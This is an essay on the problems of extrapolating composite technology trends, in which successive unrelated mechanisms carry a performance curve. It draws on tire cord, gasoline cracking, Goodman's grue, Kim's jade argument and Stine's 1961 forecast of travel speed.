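# Extrapolating trends made of successive, unrelated mechanisms

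## Composite trends and the problem of projecting them

A composite trend is a long-run trend in which different mechanisms produce successive parts. One example is the improvement of tire cord, the fiber that reinforces a tire's rubber. Manufacturers made it from cotton, then rayon, nylon and polyester, and each new fiber continued the improvement on a common performance index after progress with the previous one had slowed. Writers have described similar trends, sometimes called meta-trends, in the speed of travel, the power of weapons, the size of the world economy and, in Ray Kurzweil's well-known chart, the amount of computing a dollar buys.

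Many of these writers then extended the line into the future. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) defines this common method, trend extrapolation, as fitting a curve to historical data and running the curve forward. With a composite trend, though, the mechanism behind today's data will often not be the one behind the predicted performance. What reason does the past trend give for expecting it to continue?

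A segment is the part of a composite trend that one mechanism produces. A transition occurs when one mechanism replaces another as the source of the trend, and the successor is the technology that continues the trend. The envelope is the curve of the best performance available from any technology at each date.

Inside a segment, progress usually slows as the mechanism nears its limits. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, gives figures for rayon cord, taken from the management consultant Richard Foster. The first $60 million of research raised its performance by 800 percent. The next $15 million added 25 percent, and the last $25 million added 5 percent. Nylon was by then the better fiber and was running into limits of its own, while polyester was still improving fast. (Foster plotted performance against research spending, not against the calendar. A forecast by date needs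 a further assumption about how quickly firms will spend.)

### The growth rate of an envelope

How can a series of mechanisms that each flatten out add up to steady exponential growth? Suppose that each mechanism climbs to a ceiling and stops there, that each successor's ceiling is r times the last one, and that a successor arrives every T years. Starting from a performance of P₀, the ceiling after n successors is P₀ × rⁿ. After t years there have been t/T successors, so the envelope follows

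P(t) = P₀ × r^(t/T) = P₀ × e^(t × ln(r)/T).

That is exponential growth at a rate of ln(r)/T, and performance doubles every T × ln(2)/ln(r) years. The long-run slope would be the same whether each mechanism rose in a straight line, followed an S-curve or jumped immediately to its ceiling.

If r = 100 and T = 20, the rate is 4.6/20, or 0.23 a year, and performance doubles about every three years. If one successor then arrives 10 years late, performance stays at the old ceiling while the extrapolated line rises by a factor of e^2.3, or 10, so the forecast becomes ten times too high. This error persists even if every later successor arrives on schedule, and shrinks only when one arrives early or overshoots. The forecast is also ten times too high at the end of a segment if the next ceiling is 10 times the last instead of 100 times.

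So the forecast depends on when successors arrive and how large they are, and the current mechanism carries no information about either. A chemist in the 1950s could have measured everything there was to measure about rayon without learning whether polyester would work. The slope doesn't help much either, since very different histories can produce the same slope. Successors that multiply performance by 10 every 10 years give the same three-year doubling as successors that multiply it by 10,000 every 40 years. But extending the trend another 15 years requires one or two more successors of a kind that has come along regularly in the first history, while in the second it may require none or a single enormous one.

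A composite trend also contains less data than its chart suggests. A line with a hundred yearly points and a transition about every 20 years contains only four or five transitions, and those are the observations that bear on the next one. Suppose the gaps between successors were 10, 15, 25 and 30 years. Their average is 20, with a standard error of about four and a half years. If r is exactly 100, moving T by one standard error either way gives a predicted gain over the next 40 years of anywhere from about 1,800-fold to about 150,000-fold, even if the hundred points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

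Forecasts within a single segment have a better record, at least for the spread of a technology. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) assembled data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested forecasts on past data withheld from the fitting. Point forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when they started at 5 percent of eventual diffusion and extended decades ahead. But this result concerns the adoption of one technology, where the number of possible users sets some ceiling, and doesn't cover the shift from one technology to another. Even for a single curve, standard fitting techniques place the ceiling too low, according to an Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. An analyst who trusts such a fit will tend to predict the end of a segment too early, which may be one reason why people who dismiss a trend as nearly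 finished are so often wrong.

Gasoline performance followed a composite trend that stopped when a new refining process brought no further gain. Refiners make much of their gasoline by cracking, which breaks heavier oils into lighter ones. The first commercial process, in 1913, used heat and pressure, and later ones introduced continuous operation and then catalysts. Ayres, using an earlier study by John Enos, reports that new processes in 1922, 1936 and 1942 improved the performance of the fuel by 21.7, 35.3 and 25.3 percent, each compared with the process before it. Together, these gains slightly more than doubled performance in the 29 years from 1913, an average of about 2.5 percent a year. An analyst who extended this trend from 1942 would have predicted fuel about 38 percent better by 1955, but the improved process that refiners introduced that year did not increase fuel performance.

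One warning sign was the rising cost of developing each successor. The original process cost $92,000 to develop, and the later ones cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million for gains of roughly the same size. An analyst who looked only at the envelope would have missed this, because r and T don't include cost.

There is also a physical reason not to expect r to stay constant. Ayres describes technical progress as a series of barriers, many of them set by the properties of matter, with open territory behind each. Turning pig iron into steel in bulk requires temperatures above about 1,540°C. Raising a furnace from 1,300 to 1,350 degrees was worth little, while raising it from 1,500 to 1,550 made cheap steel possible, and with it skyscrapers and mass-produced cars. The next 50 degrees were again worth much less. How much a successor adds depends on where the next threshold lies, and the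 size of the previous step is a poor guide to that.

### Grue, and why a good fit is not enough

An extrapolation assumes that r and T will stay roughly what they have been. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no past regularity can guarantee its own continuation, an argument that applies equally to every regularity, including the daily sunrise. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more specific problem. Even if people may reasonably project some regularities into the future, they still need a way to tell which ones.

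The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the difficulty with two examples. Finding that a piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that a man in a room is a third son gives no support to the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same logical form, so form can't explain the difference. "Conducts electricity" is projectable when said of copper, meaning that its observed instances give reason to expect further instances, while "is a third son" is not projectable when said of the men in a room.

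Goodman's own example concerns emeralds. Pick some future date t, and call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Since anyone can invent any number of such predicates, fit to the evidence cannot by itself justify a projection.

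Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words are taken as basic, so the date in "grue" doesn't make it a trick word. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before t and otherwise green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so to that person "green" is the word with the date in it. Neither grammar nor logic makes one vocabulary more basic than the other.

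According to Goodman, past use breaks the tie between "green" and "grue". People have used "green" and its equivalents in many predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectable if it has some support, has no counterexamples, still has untested cases, and overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

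This disposes of grue but helps much less with a composite trend, where the rival to "performance doubles every three years" is "performance doubles every three years until the present mechanism reaches its ceiling, and then levels off". Before the ceiling, the two fit the data equally well, just as green and grue do. But the second hypothesis uses only ordinary terms, and engineers have projected leveling-off about as often as exponential growth, with some success. Goodman provided for this case. When two conflicting hypotheses have equal support and neither overrides the other, neither is projectible under his rules. For a composite trend close to the end of a segment, that seems to describe the forecaster's predicament accurately without resolving it.

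Entrenchment also faces the more basic objection that it makes projectability depend on which words people happen to have used, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Goodman was content with that, but someone predicting the color of the next emerald may not be, because a long habit of saying "green" is a fact about speakers, and it is unclear why emeralds should match it. A defender can reply that "green" became entrenched because predictions made with it came true, whereas those made with a grue-like word whose date has already passed would have failed. That reply seems correct, but it justifies projecting "green" by its record of successful predictions rather than by how long people have used the word.

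The philosopher of science John Norton goes further and looks for the answer in facts about the subject matter. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, Norton (2004) argues that green and grue are perfectly symmetrical only in contrived settings, such as an imaginary world containing almost nothing but emeralds. In ordinary settings people know more, for instance that an emerald's color comes from its chemistry and that the chemistry won't change because a date has passed. On this view the riddle defeats only those accounts of induction that cannot use such facts, chiefly the crude rule that lets anyone infer "all As are B" from some As that are B, whatever B may be. Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* extends this to induction in general, arguing that inductive inferences are warranted by facts that hold in particular domains, and so "all inductive inference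 is local". For example, a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271°C support the claim that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally agree in such properties.

Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction* offers another answer and notes that no solution has wide acceptance 70 years after Goodman's book. Norton's approach is the most useful of these answers for judging forecasts, because it turns a vague worry into a question one can check, namely which facts would make the next transition likely.

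The physics or chemistry of a mechanism can justify projecting a single segment of a trend. Projecting a composite trend requires facts that hold across mechanisms with little in common. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a similar problem about generalizing over jade, a single name for two different minerals. The best candidate for such a fact is probably that people deliberately search for new mechanisms. Around 1940, managers at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out that demand for electromechanical relays was growing so fast that telephone switching would use huge amounts of power by the 1960s. They began looking for a low-power switch, and by 1948 a small team had made working transistors. The approaching limit of relays thus helped bring about their successor. Ayres thinks that technically informed people foresaw the great majority of major opportunities, and cites simultaneous inventions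 as evidence. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

When many people have a strong motive to find a successor, that is a good reason to expect a transition, so successors should not be treated as wholly unpredictable. It is a weaker reason to expect the transition on time. Because the hydrogen bomb followed quickly on the fission bomb, most scientists at first assumed that fusion reactors would not be much harder to build than fission reactors. Then they discovered unknown instabilities in hot plasma. Ayres noted in 1987 that the expected date of a practical fusion plant was moving further away each year. The predicted timing was wrong by decades, even though the motive was strong and many people were searching.

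### Many curves through the same points

Goodman's riddle has a version in numbers, which is closer to what a trend forecaster does. Harman (1988) gives an example in which four data points all lie on the line F(X) = 2X. They lie equally well on

F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9),

because the added product is zero at X = 1, 3, 4 and 9, which is where the data are. At X = 10 the straight line gives 20 and the other curve gives 398. Multiply the added product by a suitable constant and the curve will pass through any value at X = 10 that one cares to name, without missing a single data point.

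People prefer the straight line, and the natural explanation is that it is simpler. Harman accepts this explanation but asks what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and why simplicity should indicate truth. The second question is the more troubling one for forecasters, because numerical patterns sometimes fail without warning. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

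In technology forecasting, the competing curves are less exotic than Harman's. They are usually the exponential and the logistic, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and bends toward a ceiling. When a logistic curve has reached some fraction of its ceiling, it lies below the exponential it started from by exactly that fraction. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the two differ by 5 percent, which the scatter in most historical data would hide. At half the ceiling, the exponential forecast has already failed because it is twice the logistic value.

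A common remedy is to penalize a curve for each adjustable number it contains, so that a more complicated curve must fit better to be chosen. This guards against Harman's wiggly curve, but not against a ceiling that the data haven't reached yet. The exponential has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a rate, and the logistic adds a third, the ceiling. When the data come from well below the ceiling, the third number barely improves the fit, so the penalty tends to favor the exponential whether or not a ceiling exists.

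### Reference classes and the analyst's choices

If forecasters can't settle the matter with a curve, they can ask how often similar trends have continued in the past. The answer depends on which trends count as similar. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a probability for a new case. Hans Reichenbach discussed the problem of choosing one in 1949, and Alan Hájek gave it a modern treatment in 2007. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a version from Hájek, in which the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the event has a different frequency in each.

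In one example, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred, one of the spectators, is both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he sneaked in is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the scouts, and 33 percent based on the Canadians. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data. The narrowest class here is Canadian scouts, but Alfred is its only member, so there are no other cases from which to estimate the probability.

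Like Alfred, the next transition in a composite trend belongs to several reference classes. A tire maker wondering whether something would replace polyester could have counted the earlier transitions in tire cord: cotton to rayon, rayon to nylon, and nylon to polyester, three successes out of three. Or they could have counted transitions across industrial chemistry, including gasoline, which stopped improving after 1942. They could also have used mature technologies in general. Ayres lists steelmaking, glassmaking, steam engines and hydraulic turbines among the fields that, as of 1987, had not had a major breakthrough for many decades.

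The narrow class looks the most relevant, but it is subject to survivorship bias. Any trend still running after three transitions has a record of three successes out of three, however risky each transition was, because trends that failed at one of them are not counted.

Having many cases can ease the problem. Roth and Tolbert show that when two models make different predictions about a large share of a population, the people they disagree about form a reference class, and the outcomes for those people can reveal that at least one of the models is wrong. An insurer with many thousands of customers can use this to improve its models. The method doesn't help with a single case, such as a forecast of one trend's next transition, unless the forecaster is willing to pool that transition with transitions in other technologies and defend the pooling.

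Choosing a reference class is one of several decisions an analyst makes when drawing a trend. The analyst's degrees of freedom are the choices of data, measure, dates and curve that the analyst could reasonably have made differently. The choice of curve alone can determine the forecast, and Tsai and colleagues hold that success depends on choosing a suitable one. An analyst can make each choice in good faith and for a sensible reason, and still end up with one of a dozen defensible forecasts.

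When a trend contains few transitions, its estimated growth rate is sensitive to where the record begins and ends. Suppose that in the earlier envelope, with r = 100 and T = 20, each successor jumps to its ceiling at once, in years 20, 40 and 60. An analyst with data from year 19 to year 61 catches three jumps and finds that performance doubles every 2.1 years. Another, with data from year 21 to year 59, catches one jump and gets a doubling time of 5.7 years. Both have about four decades of accurate data on the same technology, but extended over another 40 years, the first trend predicts a gain of more than 500,000-fold and the second a gain of about 130-fold. Real segments are smoother than this, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

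Whether there is a trend at all can depend on the choice of measure. Compared with the original 1942 version, the 1955 cracking process did not improve the performance of gasoline, but it raised output per hour of labor by 225 percent and output per unit of energy by 333 percent. The composite trend therefore ended in 1942 when measured by fuel quality but was still rising in 1955 when measured by labor productivity.

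## Jade and categories with several mechanisms

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different molecular structures. People once took them for one mineral. Kim (1992) used this fact in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* to argue that a category covering several mechanisms is not projectable as a whole, even if every member examined so far fits the generalization. A composite trend is such a category. If Kim is right, the records of cotton, rayon, nylon and polyester may give no support to a forecast about the next fiber.

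Kim was writing about minds. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam had pointed out that an octopus can feel pain although its brain is very unlike a human one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument that different physical states can produce the same mental state in different creatures, so the mental state can't be identical with any one of them. Jerry Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), concluded that fields such as psychology and economics have their own laws, which don't reduce to the laws of physics. Kim granted that many mechanisms can produce pain, but doubted that a category with many mechanisms could appear in scientific laws at all.

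### From jade to pain to trends

Take the claim "jade is green", and suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. Then someone goes back through the records and discovers that all the pieces were jadeite. "Jade is green" joins two claims, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green. The samples strongly support the claim about jadeite and give no support to the one about nephrite, so nobody should regard the joint claim as well confirmed, although every sample fitted it. (Nephrite may well be green. Kim's point concerns what the samples give anyone reason to believe.)

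If the joint claim counted as confirmed, evidence would be absurdly easy to get. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical example. Suppose 50,000 people with arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it helped them all. Each of them is also a person with "arthritis or lupus". If their records confirmed that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus. But the records contain no information about lupus, and the same argument would work for any other disease.

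In Kim's argument, the problem with jade is that it groups unlike things together, and describing a category with "or" is harmless in itself. Every emerald is either African or non-African, so "emeralds are green" also joins two claims, but nobody thinks that a geologist must gather new evidence on each continent. According to Kim, African and non-African emeralds are alike in the relevant way, while jadeite and nephrite are different chemical kinds, and a mineral's microstructure explains many of its important properties. The argument therefore needs a factual premise about what determines the property in question, much as Norton's account of induction does.

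Kim then applies it to pain. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks we shouldn't expect the same of Martians whose pain comes from a quite different physical mechanism, because the regularity holds in humans because of how human brains are wired. There can be a theory of human pain and another of reptilian pain, but no single theory of pain, just as there is no theory of jade beyond the theories of its two minerals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes Kim as reversing the original argument, since the variety of mechanisms had been the main reason for thinking psychology independent.

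In the same way, "tire cord improves by so many percent a decade" combines claims about cotton, rayon, nylon, polyester and whatever replaces polyester. The records cover only the first four. A jade collector could get the missing data by testing some nephrite, but a forecaster can't, because there is no data on the next mechanism yet.

How different the mechanisms are depends on the property. Cotton and rayon are both cellulose, so switching from one to the other is more like going from African emeralds to other emeralds. Nylon and polyester are synthetic, but they are also made of long-chain molecules, and the strength of all four fibers depends on how well the chains line up. An analyst who knew this had some reason to expect that better alignment would strengthen a fifth polymer, but no reason to expect the same of steel wire, which tire makers also use.

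The comparison with jade understates the forecaster's evidence in one respect. Kim's collector had only jadeite, whereas a forecaster usually has several mechanisms. If someone had tested a dozen different minerals sold as jade and found them all green, they could reasonably expect the thirteenth to be green too. Ruth Millikan describes a similar higher-level induction in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999). A chemist needs only one pure sample to determine the boiling point of diethyl ether, because for most compounds all samples boil at the same temperature. But the strength of this kind of evidence depends on how many minerals were tested, not how many stones. For a trend, it depends on the number of mechanisms, which is usually small.

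Also, greenness is a property of a single piece of jade, whereas the growth rate of an envelope depends on the size and spacing of successors, r and T, and therefore on how people find them. The search could work in much the same way from one transition to the next, even if the fibers had nothing in common. This is probably the best answer to Kim on behalf of trend forecasters. It doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because searches by a lone inventor, a corporate laboratory and a wartime government program may differ as much as jadeite and nephrite do.

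### Three replies and what they concede

Fodor (1997), in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*, replied that reliable large-scale regularities plainly exist and that very different physical mechanisms produce them. Mountains are made of many different materials, but geologists still generalize about them. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, discusses another of Fodor's examples, Gresham's law. When two kinds of money have the same face value, people hoard the kind that is intrinsically worth more, and it drops out of circulation. Fodor used the law to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s, when large amounts of paper money were entering the economy. The law is supposed to hold whether money is metal, paper or an electronic record.

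Fodor also thought jade was a poor model for pain. In his view, only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade, whereas the list of things that could produce pain is open. Silicon, for example, could produce pain even if it doesn't now. Block answers that an open list, if anything, makes Kim's argument stronger. That seems right for trends, because the next entry on an open list can always be unlike all the earlier ones.

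As Block notes, Fodor agrees with Kim that a list of dissimilar mechanisms is not itself a proper scientific category. Fodor also concedes in his reply that he can't explain why there should be stable regularities above the level of physics, writing, "I don't even know how to think about why." Loewer reads Fodor as holding that higher-level laws exist over and above the laws of physics, and finds this immensely implausible. But Loewer also describes a more modest view, on which a biologist can have good evidence for a law without knowing how physics makes it true.

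This view helps the forecaster a little, because it means an unexplained regularity can still be evidence. But Gresham's law is easier to trust than most composite trends because it does have an explanation. The kinds of money vary, but people's preference for keeping the more valuable kind is much the same everywhere. Millikan argues more generally that when social scientists generalize across very different cultures, the cases mainly have human psychology in common.

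Block tries to supply the explanation that Fodor lacked. His "Disney Principle" is that laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a given job. In Disney films teacups think and talk, but a real teacup doesn't have enough structure to do either. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also push different mechanisms toward similar results, but Block thinks that on their own they usually produce only superficial similarities. For example, people design pens not to dissolve in ink, but there are no deep scientific laws of pens.

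The similarities go deeper when the job is difficult and there are few ways to do it. Eyes evolved more than once, and every eye has to get light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it. Few materials are transparent enough for that, so unrelated eyes have to be alike in some ways, whether or not selection favored those particular features.

Block's best example of a property that carries over from one mechanism to another comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how animals generalize between stimuli. The probability that they treat a new stimulus like an old one falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. Shepard found this curve in pigeons' color perception and in people's perception of Morse code, among other cases. Block would expect it in the next evolved creature too. By contrast, some pilots in unpressurized aircraft during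 the Second World War felt pain from old dental work again. This effect is probably a by-product of human wiring, and there is little reason to expect it in a creature wired differently.

Block concludes that a category can be projectable for some properties and much less so for others. The answer to whether a given property marks out a real kind is usually "Yes and no, to various degrees." Green jadeite even slightly supports the claim that nephrite is green. But Block concedes that Kim is right about by-products and probably right that there is no science of all possible perception. Block also admits that nobody knows how strong nature's constraints are, so nobody knows how far Kim is wrong.

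Shepard's curve is encouraging for forecasters, because it is a numerical regularity that different mechanisms share. But Shepard also showed that a well-designed creature would have such a curve, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and environment. To project a growth rate with the same confidence, a forecaster would need to derive it from facts that will still hold after the mechanism changes.

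Millikan concedes the most to Kim. Jadeite and nephrite have many properties in common, but for different reasons, so nothing about jade as such supports an inference from one to the other. Selection for the same function gives little more support for such inferences. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions, using different bones and muscles. Selection explains why they share the motion, but doesn't imply that they are alike in anything else.

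Millikan also warns against regularities that are true by definition. The philosopher David Papineau had remarked that all hot water heaters have thermostats, although manufacturers build the thermostats in different ways. The heater in Millikan's childhood home was a tank over a coal furnace, with no thermostat. If people now use "hot water heater" only for devices with a thermostat, Papineau's remark is only true by definition. Trend forecasters can easily make the same mistake by claiming that every successor so far has continued the trend. If a mechanism counts as a successor only when it continues the trend, this claim can't help predict whether or when another successor will arrive.

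Millikan defends a different sort of category, the historical kind, whose members resemble one another because of a causal link between them. Usually they were copied from one another or from a common model, or were shaped by the same continuing environment. The 1969 Plymouth Valiants, for example, were built from one plan with the same materials and machines, so someone who has seen the fenders rust out on a few can expect it on the rest. Such generalizations have exceptions, because copying is imperfect and environments change. They also apply only within the lineage. On this view, human psychology can be a science, but it gives no grounds for conclusions about Martians with a separate history.

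### What could tie segments together

The dispute suggests three things that could connect the segments of a trend: a constraint on every mechanism, a selection pressure that acts on them all, and descent, in which each generation of tools helps to build the next. A trend may have more than one of these, but each needs different evidence. People often use an argument for one to support a forecast that only another could justify.

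A shared constraint can support very exact predictions. Any heat engine, whether it runs on steam or gasoline, can turn at most a fraction 1 − Tc/Th of its heat into work, where Th and Tc are the absolute temperatures at which it takes in and gives off heat. If those are 900 and 300 kelvin, the limit is two thirds, even for engines that nobody has designed yet. But this limit is only an upper bound, and we can't infer from it whether engines will reach it or how fast they will improve. The best evidence for a constraint comes from physics or direct measurement, independently of the trend. It also helps if dissimilar mechanisms have stalled at the same point.

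A constraint could also limit the pace. Suppose each new process needs a new plant, which takes eight years to build and pay off, and each process is four times as good as the last. Then performance can't double faster than once every four years, whatever the mechanism. This is only an upper bound, so to predict a steady rate, an analyst would also have to show that the industry always moves as fast as the limit allows and that later processes will bring the same fourfold gain.

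A shared selection pressure is a lasting demand for the same kind of improvement. Evidence for it would include buyers who paid for better performance before and after each transition, and research money that moved to new candidates as the old mechanism stalled. A case where demand shifted to something else and progress on the original measure slowed would be stronger evidence. A rise in performance is weak evidence, because it is easy to invent a story afterward about why a feature was favored. Block gives the example of pain. Distracting pain would hinder someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle, yet it seems obvious that evolution would favor it because it makes creatures deal with the cause.

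Selection is a reason to expect some further improvement but a weak guide to its timing, because demand alone can't supply candidates, as the delays to fusion power suggest. Selection leads to a steady rate only in special circumstances, such as when firms treat the trend as a target and spend more whenever they fall behind. An analyst could check whether spending rose after slow years. Firms can keep this up only while their budgets keep pace with rising development costs, like those of the gasoline refiners.

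Descent requires evidence that an earlier technology contributed something specific to a later one, such as a machine that made the parts for its successor or a design that engineers carried over. Coming first isn't enough. Bell's search for a replacement for the relay shows selection with little descent, because a transistor controls current inside a semiconductor crystal and its design takes almost nothing from a relay's moving contacts. The useful test is whether people with the newer tools develop the next generation faster than people with the older ones.

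Even a strong effect of this kind needn't produce a steady rate. Suppose that performance P improves according to

dP/dt = k × P^a,

where k sets the overall speed and a measures how strongly better tools speed up further progress. If a = 1, growth is exponential, and with k = 0.1 a year performance doubles every 6.9 years. Starting from P = 1 with the same k but a = ½, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second takes 11.7, and each one after that takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. If a = 2, the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and P becomes infinite after 10 years, so something must interrupt the pattern before then.

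In all three cases each generation helps to build the next, and performance keeps improving. Only a = 1 gives the straight line on a logarithmic chart that forecasters usually extend. Better tools raise a, and remaining problems that get harder lower it, but there is no general reason for the two effects to balance at 1. Past doubling times can show that they did balance. But if a new mechanism makes less use of the old tools, k or a can change at the transition, and forecasters can't get the new values from earlier measurements.

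## The speed of travel, 1953 to 1982

In 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, forecast that vehicles carrying people would reach near-infinite speed by 1982. He extrapolated a composite trend in travel speed that ran from walking to rockets. According to Stine, Air Force staff had used the same trend in 1953 to predict the date of the first satellite almost exactly.

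Stine's curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from the essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", starts in 30,000 BC, when people walked at 4 mph and ran at 10. Horses reach 30 mph by about 2000 BC, and ships reach about 40 by 1800. Trains go from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Airplanes begin at 30 mph in 1903 and reach 200 in the 1920s, 500 in the late 1930s, Mach 1 (the speed of sound) in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952. The curve ends with ballistic rockets, which by 1961 had taken uncrewed craft to orbital velocity, about 17,500 mph, and to escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, enough to leave the Earth for good.

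Stine noticed that each device improves fast and then levels off near its practical limit, while the combined curve keeps getting steeper. The combined curve bent upward even when Stine plotted speed on a logarithmic scale. It still did when Stine also plotted time on a reversed logarithmic scale, which stretches out recent years and compresses distant ones. Stine concluded that the curve would reach infinity by 1982, or possibly sooner.

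Some of the points are doubtful. The fastest clipper ships of the 1850s reached about 25 mph, so ships probably never belonged on the envelope. The first Mach 2 flight took place in November 1953.

A bigger problem is that Stine's curve covers crewed "and/or" uncrewed devices. Every point before the rockets is the speed of a person traveling, while the later points are satellites and probes. If uncrewed objects count, the curve should start much higher and climb less steeply, because a musket ball already traveled at about 1,000 mph in the 1740s and a German V-2 rocket reached about 3,500 mph in 1944. If only crewed vehicles count, the record just before Yuri Gagarin's orbital flight in April 1961 was about 2,900 mph, set in an X-15 rocket plane. Much of the curve's bend in the 1950s comes from the switch to uncrewed devices.

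### The satellite forecast

By Stine's account, staff at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the speed curve in 1953 to convince people that spaceflight was coming and that the Air Force should act. Officers read from the curve that vehicles would reach orbital velocity in late 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterward. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe reached roughly escape velocity in January 1959.

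Stine's story is at best weak evidence for the method, because he told it eight years later, when the outcome was known. He worked closely with William O. Davis, a former chief of the same office, who was a likely source. But his account doesn't include the 1953 chart, the margin of error or any other forecasts the staff made from such curves, and people tend to retell the forecasts that came true.

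A curve could still have given such a date. Stine dates Mach 1 to 1947 and Mach 2 to 1952, and orbital velocity is about 26 times the speed of sound at high altitude. A straight line through the two points reaches orbital velocity in the 2070s. An exponential, which doubles every five years, reaches it around 1971. (Stine says that science fiction writers, who used an exponential, had expected spaceflight around 1975.) A hyperbola, the curve that results when a = 2 in the growth equation dP/dt = k × P^a, reaches it in 1956.

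On a hyperbola, speed doubles whenever the time left before it becomes infinite halves. This curve has ten years left in 1947 and five in 1952, so it reaches infinity in 1957, about five months after passing orbital velocity. It comes within about a year of the right date for Sputnik but is useless soon afterward. Stine doesn't say what formula the Air Force staff used, and they may have drawn the line by eye. But if they used anything like a hyperbola, the good forecast of orbital velocity and the absurd forecast of infinite speed came from the same assumption. The good forecast also depends on a wrong date for Mach 2. With the correct date, the curve reaches orbital velocity in 1959.

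### Why orbit was a safer bet

In 1953 the successor to the airplane already existed. V-2s had been flying for years, and in 1948 a technical group advising the US military had judged an Earth satellite clearly feasible, though not worth its cost. Engineers could check this with the rocket equation,

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where Δv is the speed a rocket can gain, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.5 km/s, including losses to gravity and air. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the fueled rocket has to weigh about 24 times as much as the empty one. That is very hard for a single rocket but feasible for one that drops its empty stages on the way up. Nobody needed a curve through horses and trains to work this out.

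There were other clues to the date of the first satellite, which the equation doesn't give. Scientists had been planning an International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program, for 1957–58. *Exploring the Unknown* traces the idea to a 1950 meeting at the physicist James Van Allen's home. Both superpowers later announced satellites for the program. A history published by NASA describes an American panel weighing three launch systems, one similar to a plan based on the Air Force's half-developed Atlas missile. So the date of the first satellite depended a good deal on military missile programs and a scientific calendar, neither of which is obviously connected to the speed of trains.

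Even people who knew that rockets would come next misjudged the timing. The introduction printed with Stine's essay lists forecasts made soon after Sputnik, when rockets had already put objects into orbit. I. M. Levitt, who directed a planetarium, expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion and got a first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine expected a man in orbit in 1967. Gagarin flew in 1961, so all three forecasts of crewed spaceflight were at least six years too late.

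Two years later *Look* published a new forecast that men would be in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969, and both dates were right. The hardware was much further along at the time of this forecast, and informed sources could say more about when it would be ready.

These mistakes support Stine's complaint that experts were too cautious. In *Conservatives*, Clauser (1967) made the same complaint about forecasts of aircraft speed, engine power and radar range. Clauser argued that engineers see the problems in front of them and imagine a natural barrier where progress will flatten out. That was a fair description of the past, but crewed speed did flatten out two years later.

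### The records and the speed of light

| Date | Craft | Top speed (mph) | Crew |
|---|---|---:|---|
| October 1957 | Sputnik 1 | about 18,000 | No |
| January 1959 | Luna 1 | about 25,000 | No |
| April 1961 | Vostok 1 (Gagarin) | about 17,500 | Yes |
| May 1969 | Apollo 10 | 24,791 | Yes |
| April 1976 | Helios 2 | about 153,000, relative to the Sun | No |
| December 2024 | Parker Solar Probe | about 430,000, relative to the Sun | No |

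Apollo 10's crew set their speed record on the way home from the Moon, and no crew had beaten it by 1982. Any crew returning from the Moon will reach Earth at about the same speed, because Earth's gravity largely determines it.

The uncrewed record kept rising, but Helios 2 and Parker got most of their speed by falling toward the Sun. Their speeds are also relative to the Sun, and by that measure a person standing still on Earth is moving at about 67,000 mph. Even Parker reached only about 0.06 percent of the speed of light.

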